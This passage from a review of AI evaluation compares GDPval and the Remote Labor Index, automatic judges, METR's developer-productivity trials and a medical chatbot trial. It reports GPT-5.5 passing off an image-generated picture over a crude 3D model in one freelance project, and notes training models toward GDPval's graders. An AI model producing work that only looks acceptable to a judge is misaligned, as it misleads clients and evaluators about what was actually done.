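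Extra computation does not help on every task. AISI saw large gains on programming and mathematics, where a model can often check its work and correct mistakes, but scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, stopped rising within the usual budget. Tokens also cost money, so a horizon measured with 2.5 million tokens is a fair guide for a customer who would pay for no more than that, but too low for one who would pay for 20 times as many.

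## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: two measures of paid work that disagree

Most of METR's tasks are technical, but two tests from autumn 2025 covered a wider range of paid work, with very different results. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model matched or beat experienced professionals on nearly half of the tasks. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the best agent matched a professional on only 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 scored 39.0% on GDPval and 1.7% on RLI, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference.

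### Office tasks written by professionals

GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP). In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations range from software developers and lawyers to registered nurses and estate agents, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025).

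Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based GDPval's tasks on their own work and supplied a finished version of each, called the deliverable. A deliverable might be a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. About two-thirds of the tasks come with reference files, and reviewers confirmed that someone else in the occupation could complete each task with the material provided. The published results cover 220 of the 1,320 tasks, and the median task in that group takes an expert five hours.

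Other experts from the same occupation then ranked the deliverables without being told which came from a model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables to be as good as the professional's or better, the highest share for any model. They could sometimes guess the source, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

A score of 47.6% is slightly further from parity than it looks, because the score counts ties as wins for the model. If graders called one comparison in ten a tie, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 55%.

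### Projects bought from freelancers

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of completed projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, and kept 240. Each project has a brief, input files and the professional's deliverable. One brief asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

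Three people compared each AI deliverable with the professional's. It passed if at least two of them thought it met the brief as well as the professional's version and a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, passed on six projects. These were mostly small jobs, worth a total of $1,720, or 1.2% of the full set's $143,991. Many failures were obvious. About 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete, 18% had corrupted files, and one video was eight seconds long when the client wanted eight minutes.

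Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful judging because almost every deliverable failed. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. More convincingly, the team reviewed every deliverable that passed and found no wrongful rejections in a random sample of 50 comparisons. A sample that small could still miss a wrongful rejection rate of nearly 6%, so Manus's true score could have been as high as about 8%.

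| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks behind the scores | 220 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects from 23 categories of freelance work |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Typical deliverables | Documents, slides and spreadsheets | 3D models, video, audio, designs and web pages |
| Question for the judges | Which deliverable is better, or are they equally good? | Is it as good as the professional's, and would a client accept it? |
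| Average time per judgement | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
| GPT-5's score | 39.0% | 1.7% |

### Why the scores were so far apart

The wording of the judges' question doesn't seem to explain the gap between GPT-5's scores on GDPval and the RLI. Although a grader can prefer a document that no client would pay for, GDPval's graders applied a stricter standard than usability. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict was that its work was usable but weaker than the professional's. Experts rated the work unfit for use in about 29% of their ratings, including 3% in which they rated it catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, roughly 18% of its deliverables were unfit (0.61 × 0.29). If usability had been the standard, its acceptance rate would have been about 82%, even further from its RLI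 score.

That 82% is probably too high, because the experts did not have to put their names to the work or send it to a customer. Still, the gap between the tests would remain if both had measured whether the work would be accepted.

The length of the projects doesn't explain the gap either. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reports that the success rate on RLI stays flat or rises slightly as the time a professional needed increases. If longer projects are no harder for models, length can't be what makes RLI harder than GDPval. Transcribing music or playtesting a game may be quick for a skilled person but beyond current models, while models can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours. On GDPval, by contrast, win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer, and METR's time horizons rest on the same pattern.

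Clear instructions made GDPval easier than much real work. The graders rated 89% of its prompts as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues tried prompts less than half as long, which left out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. But RLI's briefs also had to contain everything needed to finish the project, and the index excluded work that requires talking to the client. Both tests therefore overstate how well models would handle a vague request, and the difference in instructions can explain only part of the gap between them.

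The most convincing explanation for the disagreement is that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. In 2025 the agents' few successes on RLI were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. A model can do these jobs by writing text or code, or by calling a specialised generator. Architecture, animation and game projects also require an agent to operate design software and inspect the result, and agents often failed to notice their own mistakes. Giving GPT-5 control of a graphical desktop didn't help. It passed two projects that way and four from a command line, though the numbers are too small to show that the desktop made it worse.

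The same weakness appeared in milder form on GDPval. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to convert its files to images and look at them removed the squares and raised its win rate by five points.

File format alone does not distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of GDPval's plain-text tasks, against 48% of tasks that asked for slides. The plain-text tasks come from different occupations than the slide tasks, so this does not show that models are worse at writing than at formatting.

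### How far each test represents office work

GDPval probably makes office work look easier than it is, because its designers left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or communication between people. Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, built a test closer to those conditions. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers set long tasks that require an agent to work with files and several applications. The best of eight agents completed 24.0% of them on a single attempt. The scoring differs from GDPval's, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but newer models still failed most of this work. Epoch's trial with its own office work had a similar result.

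Developers can also train models specifically to score higher on GDPval. OpenAI says it did this successfully with an experimental version of GPT-5. The training may have made the model better at office work in general, but it may also have taught the model what GDPval's graders like.

RLI has the opposite bias. It excluded content writing and related categories partly because AI could already do many of the projects. It also left out back-end programming, team projects, anything its viewing software could not display and, for privacy reasons, most legal work. The remaining projects are heavy on design and media, so the 2.5% was not an estimate for remote work as a whole. If, for example, the excluded writing made up a tenth of the market and models could do half of it, the combined rate would have been 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 7%.

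Neither test measures how a second professional would have done on the same tasks. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their own projects had already merged, and a second freelancer would fail to match the first on some RLI projects. RLI's judges were told to overlook small flaws if the professional's version had similar ones, so a competent freelancer would probably pass well over half the time. But the human level is still below 100%, which matters more as models' scores rise.

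### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Published | System | Projects passed (%) | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 | Its own scaffold, cap of $30 per project |
| By early July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17 | Claude Cowork |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25 | Codex with a critic agent, $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33 | Claude Code with a critic agent, $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 | Claude Code with a critic agent, $150 |
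| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 | Not given beside the score |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3 | Not given beside the score |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 | High effort |

Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the judges had assessed only 218 of the model's 240 projects when the US government restricted access to it. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. 凤凰网 reported that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, so leaving them out is unlikely to have changed the result much. The Center for AI Safety now lists the score as 15.8%.

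The 41.3% comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page that refers readers to the model's system card for methods. Three things suggest that it is an ordinary RLI result: the November percentages all correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240 (99 for Fable 5.2), 230 of the projects are private, and Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, runs the manual evaluations. With 240 projects, the margin of error is about six points either way, so chance cannot explain the jump from the 17.9% that Anthropic lists for Fable 5.1.

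Part of the rise since 2025 came from a better set-up. The early agents stopped because they judged the work finished, after spending an average of $2.34 per project. None reached the $30 cap, so raising the cap alone would have changed nothing. In the July 2026 set-up, a critic agent opens the files, takes screenshots and lists faults as a demanding client would. The working agent then revises until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. The agents have up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional applications.

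In July, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, listed no model in both set-ups, so the effect of changing the set-up is uncertain. The score doubled between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, when both the model and the set-up changed. Even if the new set-up caused all of that doubling, it would account for a factor of two in a total rise of more than sixteenfold. Its effect could be larger if stronger models make better use of a critic, as AISI found they do with extra tokens. Fable 5 then scored almost twice as much as Opus 4.8 with the same tools and a larger budget, mainly to cover higher prices per token.

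The original 2.5% from the 2025 test may understate what the models of the time could do with more elicitation effort, since a customer can also use a critic agent. Running one of those models through the improved set-up would show by how much.

In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) warns against reading 41.3% as the share of jobs that AI will remove, and against extrapolating the score's growth. The score has doubled about every three months, but two more doublings would take it past 100%.

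### A judge that was right about older models

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The team adjusted the agent's pass threshold until it passed about 3% of the work of four older models, close to the 3.3% that human judges had passed, and then used it to judge the work of two newer models.

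| Model | Passed by people (%) | Passed by the automatic judge (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3 | about 3 | about 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25 | 17.9 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33 | 18.8 | 2.3 |

The algebra in section 1 shows that the judge's false-positive rate, the share of bad deliverables it passed, was at least four times as high for GPT-5.5 as for the older models. The judge passed only 3% of the older models' deliverables, so it can have passed at most about 3% of their bad ones. For GPT-5.5, even if it passed every good deliverable, it must also have passed (0.179 − 0.0625)/(1 − 0.0625), or about 12%, of the bad ones. A correction based on the older models' error rates would therefore have left most of the inflation in place.

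One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can miss a fault. The client wanted photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, which requires the design software skills that the agents doing the work lack.

The critic agent may have made the problem worse. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had revised their work in response to another AI's objections, which would remove only the faults an AI can detect. An automatic judge that misses similar faults would then pass too much of their work.

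The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A developer could use it to help choose between two versions of an agent, but its pass rate would mislead a company that wanted to know how much work it could hand over to an agent.

GDPval's automatic grader has a similar limit. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Two graders who tossed coins to pick a winner would agree about half the time, so the grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement above chance. The grader, which is based on GPT-5, was least reliable on work from OpenAI's stronger models. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the grader's errors favour the models or the professionals, which matters more for a score.

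People may become more lenient judges too. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement between judges to fall as AI work became more complex. In an 11-minute inspection, a judge can reject an empty file but may miss a wrong measurement in a tidy floor plan. The team could recheck every pass when there were only a few, but Fable 5.2 has 99 passes.

### GDPval in 2026

The most recent results for the kind of work GDPval tests come from GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis that rates models instead of comparing them with professionals. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first in June, with 1932 points. CodingFleet lists 1890 for Opus 4.8, 1769 for GPT-5.5 and 1314 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and credits the figures to Anthropic.

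If these ratings use the chess scale from section 4, Fable 5's 42-point lead means it would win about 56% of comparisons with Opus 4.8. On RLI, it passed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 did. Among the November models, Fable 5.2 again passed almost twice as many RLI projects as Opus 5.5, but its rating was slightly lower (1785 against 1800) on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work in Anthropic's table. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D design, animation and video. Much of its gain on RLI may therefore come from better design work, which would be of little use to an accountant or a lawyer.

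### Were other benchmarks misleading in 2025?

The rise in RLI scores from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year weakens one version of the criticism that high scores on other benchmarks meant little. The initial 2.5% had looked like proof of that criticism, and Mazeika and colleagues contrasted it with rapid progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning. If the gains on other benchmarks had come mainly from leaked questions or lenient graders, the same series of models would probably not have improved so quickly on private projects that people judge by hand.

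The rise does not show that models could replace professionals in 2025. A client who hired an agent that autumn because of its mathematics or coding scores would have had to reject nearly all its design work. Other benchmarks may have had fairly accurate scores and still had a very large proxy gap (section 1) for this kind of work. That gap has since narrowed.

A pass-or-fail measure can also make steady progress look like no progress followed by a leap. Suppose a project has ten parts that must all be right, and an agent gets each one right independently with probability q. It then completes the project with probability q¹⁰, which is about 2.5% at q = 0.69 and about 41% at q = 0.915. A test that marked each part separately would show an improvement from 69% to 91.5%, while the share of finished projects rose sixteenfold. Real projects are less regular, but the example shows how an agent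 can get most parts of a job right and still produce almost no acceptable work. There is a hint of this in RLI's data, where direct comparisons between agents in 2025 showed newer models improving while all of them passed fewer than 3% of the projects.

### The cost of checking and redoing the work

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time a professional would save by trying a model first. Measured by running time alone, GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts and 474 times cheaper. But someone has to check the result and redo the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

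T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's running time, R the time to check its work, w the share of tasks on which its work is good enough, and H the time the expert would need alone. With H at 404 minutes, R at 109, M at about 4.5 and w at 0.39, T is about 360 minutes. The 90-fold advantage shrinks to 1.12, a saving of 11%. For GPT-4o, with w at 0.125, the expert would have been faster without the model.

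The estimate may be too pessimistic, because it treats every deliverable that lost to the professional's as useless, though many were usable or needed only a small repair. But it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the expert fails to notice. Even with a perfect model (w = 1), checking time would limit the expert to working about 3.6 times faster, unless checking also became quicker.

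RLI's budgets raise a similar problem. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each success would have cost about $950, including the failures, compared with an average of $633 per project for a freelancer. Actual spending was lower because the Center for AI Safety set the cap so that most projects would finish within it. The client would also have had to examine and reject about five deliverables for every good one, or between one and two at Fable 5.2's pass rate.

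## Randomised trials of people working with AI

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the 11% time saving for GPT-5, whereas a randomised trial measures the effect directly. Researchers randomly choose the tasks on which people can use AI, then compare the results with and without it. Two such trials, one with programmers and one with members of the public seeking medical advice, found no benefit from models that did well when tested alone.

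### Sixteen developers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

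Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, that would take no more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks in total and reported the time they spent on each, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

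METR defined the tasks before randomly assigning them because earlier studies had often measured output by counting lines of code or pull requests. Both counts can rise without more work getting done, for instance if a model writes longer code or a developer splits one change into several.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

ln T = α + β · AI + δ · ln F + ε

Here T is the time the task took, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI, which adjusts for the task's difficulty, and ε is the remaining variation. The percentage change in time with AI is e^β − 1. The estimated β was about 0.17, a 19% increase in time. Simply comparing average times gave a 34% increase, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder.

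The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. If the analysis accounts for random variation in which developers took part as well as in the tasks, the interval widens somewhat and might include zero. The trial is therefore only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but much stronger evidence against the large speed-up that almost everyone had expected.

### Slower while feeling faster

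Before they started, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, as economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

A developer who spends 119 minutes on a task with AI and believes that AI saved 20% must think the task would have taken 149 minutes by hand, but the trial suggests about 100. The developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, but they misjudged how much AI contributed. This mistake is easy to make because nobody does the same task both with and without AI and can compare the times.

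Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Working slightly longer for less effort can be a sensible choice. But workers who are asked in a survey how much time AI saves them may report how easy the work felt instead.

### Why AI cost them time

METR's staff watched recordings of the developers' screens and labelled what they were doing. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting the AI's output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They were also idle slightly more often. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code.

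The formula in section 8 helps to explain why this could take more time than it saved. By that formula, trying a model first saves time only if M + R < wH. If 44% of the model's work is good enough (w = 0.44), waiting (M) and checking (R) must together take less than 44% of the time needed to do the work by hand (H). The real threshold is lower, because developers often had to rewrite code they had accepted. Knowing the project well also shortens the work by hand much more than it shortens checking, which makes the threshold harder to meet.

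The trial's data fit this explanation. Developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change) thought AI had saved three hours, though the trial gives reason to distrust such estimates. Developers also complained that the models lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking lines of code had to stay so that older software would keep working.

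Review standards mattered too, as they did for the maintainers in section 6. A model could score well on SWE-bench and still slow down an expert who had to bring its patches up to a project's standards.

A trial at Google had the opposite result. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 96 of the company's engineers finished a complex task about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error. The researchers set the task, so the engineers had not spent years working on that code. The two results are compatible if AI helps most when people do not know the code well. Becker and colleagues say that AI could greatly speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code.

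### Objections to the trial

One objection is that the developers were beginners with Cursor. Only 44% had used it before, although METR gave them basic training. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference to the result. The only developer initially known to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor seemed to work about 25% faster with it, which suggested that practice might help. But a second developer, who had been slower with AI, later told METR that they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. Across these two developers, the effect was roughly zero. The trial is too small to show how much practice matters.

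The result could also be wrong because developers timed themselves. METR checked their times against the screen recordings and found a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own figures for the same tasks. Developers might also have done more work on each task when they had AI, but those who said they did were slowed down less than the others.

The choice of tasks is harder to defend. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, the trial missed some of the work where AI was most useful. This became a much bigger problem when METR tried to repeat the trial.

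### The developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI (%) | Confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
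| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19 | +2 to +39 |
| Second experiment, returning developers | 10 | −18 | −38 to +9 |
| Second experiment, new developers | 47 | −4 | −15 to +9 |

Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. The interval for the returning developers barely overlaps with the first trial's, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole change. However, six of the original developers did not take part again, and those who did left out some of their work.

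More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the experiment for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

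A small amount of such selection can hide a large effect. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks that developers submit, as it did for the new group. Suppose also that they hold back one task in ten, and that AI would save 90% of the time on those, as in the earlier example of 20 hours cut to two. If every task would take equally long without AI, the true saving is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 90%, or 12.6%, about three times the measured 4%.

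A reanalysis of the data supports METR's account. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers who held back the tasks they most wanted to do with AI therefore probably held back those with the largest time savings.

The time per task had also become harder to interpret. Developers may work on something else while an agent runs, so those hours cannot all be counted toward one task. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

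METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and tasks that developers cannot choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop developers from holding back tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

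Neither experiment includes the time a colleague spends reviewing the finished code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs and incidents had grown several times faster than those gains. These growth rates have different starting points, so they do not show that these problems outweigh the benefits, and AI use was not randomly assigned. The data do suggest that some of the time a developer saves becomes work for someone else.

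### Ten invented patients and 1,298 real people

In the medical trial, all participants worked on cases from the same set and could not hold back the hard ones. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024 and published the results in Nature Medicine in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Bean had also led the review of 445 benchmarks described in section 1.

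Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

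The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models. The table compares the results.

| | GPT-4o (%) | Llama 3 (%) | Command R+ (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 94.9 |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 | 68.6 |
| Participant named a relevant condition | | | | under 34.5 |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 | 56.3 |
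| Participant chose the right course of action | | | | under 44.2 |

The chatbots did not help people choose a course of action, and people who used them were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. This implies that the control group also did badly, with a success rate of no more than about 48%.

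### Where the right answer got lost

The first drop, from 95% to 69%, happened during the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. One user with gallstone symptoms did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Details that users left out do not excuse every bad answer. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which may explain the different advice. But a doctor who heard the other symptoms would have asked the first person how the headache began.

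The second, larger loss came between the conversation and the final answer. A relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations but appeared in fewer than 35% of final answers, so participants used at most about half of the correct suggestions they received. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* explains that they did not always notice or remember the diagnosis. They also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

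The scoring may explain part of the gap between 95% and 34.5%. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong conditions were not penalised. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that named five would have more chances of a match.

The course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to choose one of five options. Participants were at least 12 points behind the models on this measure, a much smaller gap than the 60 points for conditions. The course of action also matters more to a patient, who can do without a diagnosis but needs to know whether to go to hospital. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). For the course of action, this overstates what the models knew,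 because they were wrong 44% of the time even when given the whole scenario.

### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

Recruiting hundreds of people to test every new model would be slow, so developers often use another model to simulate the patient. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o the scenario and had it consult each of the three chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants.

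The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten patients got the course of action right or all ten got it wrong. One model played every patient, so the simulation lacked the variety of real people, who may ask only whether stress could be the cause, or leave out a symptom to test the chatbot.

A simulation could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find hard. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients did ten points better on a scenario at choosing a course of action, real people did only about three points better. There was no visible relationship for naming conditions. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only ten scenarios per model, and a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

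Exam questions were also a poor guide to how well people did with a model's help. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions on the conditions in the trial from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

Even with simulated patients in place of people, the result was 60.7%, well below the 95% the models reached on their own, so some of the loss comes from holding a conversation. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites research in which models did much worse when they received information over several turns than all at once.

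### Two kinds of loss

In the medical trial, the 95% was probably an accurate score for naming conditions from a complete description. The scenarios were new, so the models could not have memorised them, and doctors had written the answer key. But the score did not measure the patient's part of the work, which includes deciding what to mention and which answer to believe. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes this criticism of medical benchmarks in general, which present cases that someone has already organised. This is a proxy gap, and a chatbot that asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation could narrow it.

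The developers, by contrast, could recognise a bad answer. They lost time because checking and correcting the models' work to their projects' standards took so long, and better questions from the model would have removed only part of that delay. Their trial also measured whether the models saved time, which an acceptance rate cannot show. A model can produce acceptable code on many tasks and still save no time if a person has to read all its output to find out which tasks it got right.

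In both trials, people's opinions of the tool were a poor guide to whether it had helped them. Participants who used GPT-4o for the medical scenarios did no better than the control group on either question, but they were more likely to say they would recommend such models for medical purposes. The other two chatbots had no such effect.

### Newer models and better-prepared users

Developers have since released far stronger models than those used in either trial. METR's second experiment partly repeats the programming trial, and its results lean towards a speed-up. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether people using those models would also do better.

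*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025 and compared an AI chatbot with ordinary internet search.

People with medical training can benefit a great deal. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 34 students with a language model gave the correct main diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. The students presumably knew which findings to mention and could judge the model's suggestions. The cases also left more room for help, as none of the students without a model correctly diagnosed the one about a rare disease of the blood vessels. But *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, describes a trial of 50 physicians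 in which using a model that did well alone did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning.

Recent models still have trouble finding out what a patient has not said. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) tested models including DeepSeek-V4-Pro in full consultations built from health records. Models from different families often questioned patients incompletely, and most tended not to ask about past illnesses. They also repeated questions the patient had already answered. The consultations did not involve members of the public, so the results are weak evidence of how often real users would go wrong.

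The closest evidence from real patients is a study at a Boston clinic, where a Google chatbot interviewed 98 people up to five days before their appointments. Their doctors received the transcripts, so patients didn't have to remember the right suggestion. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the chatbot's suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these patients were better off than they would have been with a questionnaire.

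## How much of the automation shortfall is a measurement artefact

A randomised trial shows what happens when particular people use a model. Researchers rely on surveys, payroll records and job advertisements to see how much work AI has taken over in a whole economy. In 2026 these sources showed wide use of AI but small effects.

### Many users, little change in employment

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists working with central banks, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. In the March version, 69% of firms used some form of AI. About nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment over the previous three years, and about as many reported none on productivity. On average, executives reported that AI had left employment unchanged and raised productivity by 0.29% over the three years.

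Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, a newsletter on AI and work, reports that a later revision put the share of firms using AI at 78%. The net effect on employment was still close to zero, but the estimated productivity gain was 0.2 percentage points a year, or about 0.6% over three years.

Official US figures on use are much lower. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it had reached about 41%, as Willison (2026) shows in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The executive survey gives higher figures partly because it counts any technology on a list that includes robotics and image processing. In its March version,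 only 41% of firms used language models to generate text.

These percentages count firms that use AI, so they don't measure R, the share of work automated. A firm counts once whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or a model handles all its customer enquiries. Most of these firms seem closer to the first case. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 66% of firms using AI relied on it only to help people with their tasks.

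The Census Bureau has also twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment. In the winter of 2023–24, when about 5% of firms used AI, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). Two years later, about 18% used AI under a broader definition of use, but only 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise found small effects on the labour market and productivity. They think the recent rise in US productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

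### Young workers and job advertisements

An economy-wide average can hide large changes for a small group. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large payroll company. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

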